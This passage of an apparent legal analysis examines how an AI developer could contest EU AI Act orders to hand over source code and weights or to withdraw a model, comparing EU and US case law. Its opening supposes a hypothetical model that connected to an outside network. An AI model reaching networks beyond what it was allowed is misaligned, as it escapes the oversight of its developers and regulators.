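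If the same rule applies to the AI Act, which seems likely, the AI Office can ask the hypothetical developer when its model connected to an outside network and who noticed, but it can't make the developer explain why its risk assessment was unlawful. This limit will rarely hinder an investigation, since the logs and internal emails are not protected.

### Business freedom, property and secrets

The Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business and the right to property, but both can easily be limited in the public interest. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the Court of Justice upheld a rule that required a broadcaster with exclusive football rights to let rivals show short extracts and to charge them no more than the cost of providing access. A limit on either right must serve a legitimate aim and be proportionate, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work as well and the burden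 isn't excessive.

Trade secrets get stronger protection when the Commission wants to share them with others. In *AKZO Chemie* (1986), the Commission had given a company's documents to a rival that had complained about it. The Court held that AKZO should have had a chance to sue first. The July rules provide that chance but guarantee little time. A company has one week to object to a disclosure and, if the Commission overrules it, at least another week to go to court. Under *Monsanto*, the American company could only seek payment after disclosure, so on this point a developer may be better off in Europe.

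### An order to hand over source code

Suppose the AI Office suspects that the hypothetical developer left dangerous results out of its safety report and orders it to give two outside experts access to its source code and weights for 30 days.

The developer would probably lose a challenge to the whole order. The Act expressly allows access to source code, and outside testing can't easily show what a filter is hiding. The developer might succeed against specific terms. An order for "all source code" would include billing software and unreleased products, and a court could annul that part, as it did in the Nexans case. If the order demanded a permanent copy of the weights, the developer could argue that tests on its own machines would work as well. It could also object to switching off the logs, because without them it might not be able to tell whether an expert had copied anything. Sealed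 logs held by a third party would meet most of that objection.

Keeping its servers outside the EU wouldn't necessarily help the developer resist an inspection. In 2024, the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend an order requiring two European subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, to hand over employees' emails stored in China.

In the United States, a developer could contest a subpoena for the same access before facing any penalty, and could delay for months. In the EU, a lawsuit doesn't suspend the order. The developer has to request a suspension separately and show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. Judges have found such harm when the Commission was about to publish alleged business secrets, but the harm from disclosure to experts bound to secrecy is harder to call irreparable. The developer would probably have to open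 its code before any court ruled on the order.

### An order to withdraw a model

Suppose instead that an evaluation finds the developer's model helps with cyberattacks, and the Commission orders the model off the European market. If a quarter of the developer's earnings come from the EU, the developer loses $5 million a day.

Two older cases show how a court might review the order. In 1998, the EU banned an antibiotic in animal feed because bacteria might become resistant to it. The manufacturer, Pfizer, argued that nobody had proved any danger to people. The Court of First Instance, now the General Court, upheld the ban in 2002 because officials may act before they have proof if the risk has some scientific support. Two months later, in *Artegodan*, the same court annulled orders withdrawing several appetite suppressants from the market, because the Commission lacked the authority to issue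 them and no new evidence had appeared since its last review.

If the Commission had good test results, it would be in the same position as the officials in *Pfizer*. The developer's best argument would be that a filter or identity checks would have been enough. It would have a strong case if the Commission had approved those safeguards six months earlier and found nothing new since. But if the court took 18 months to rule, the developer would lose about $2.7 billion while it waited. It would struggle to get a suspension in the meantime, because EU judges don't normally treat financial loss as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival.

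American courts can act faster. Judge Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. But part of that difference comes from the statutes rather than the rights. A developer in the United States can argue that no law authorises a halt, while Article 93 plainly authorises one in Europe. The European developer would, however, be entitled to written grounds that a court could test, and that requirement would have made an order like the one in June 2026 much harder to defend.

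The EU is also less likely to pay compensation. In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), Scottish fish farmers had to destroy their stock because of disease, and the Court of Justice held that the right to property did not entitle them to compensation. The American turkey farmers in *Yancey* did receive compensation, but their birds were healthy. Even when the Commission's order is unlawful, a company can recover damages only for a sufficiently serious breach of its rights. Artegodan won its case about the appetite suppressants, but its claim for damages finally failed in 2012, 12 years after the withdrawal.
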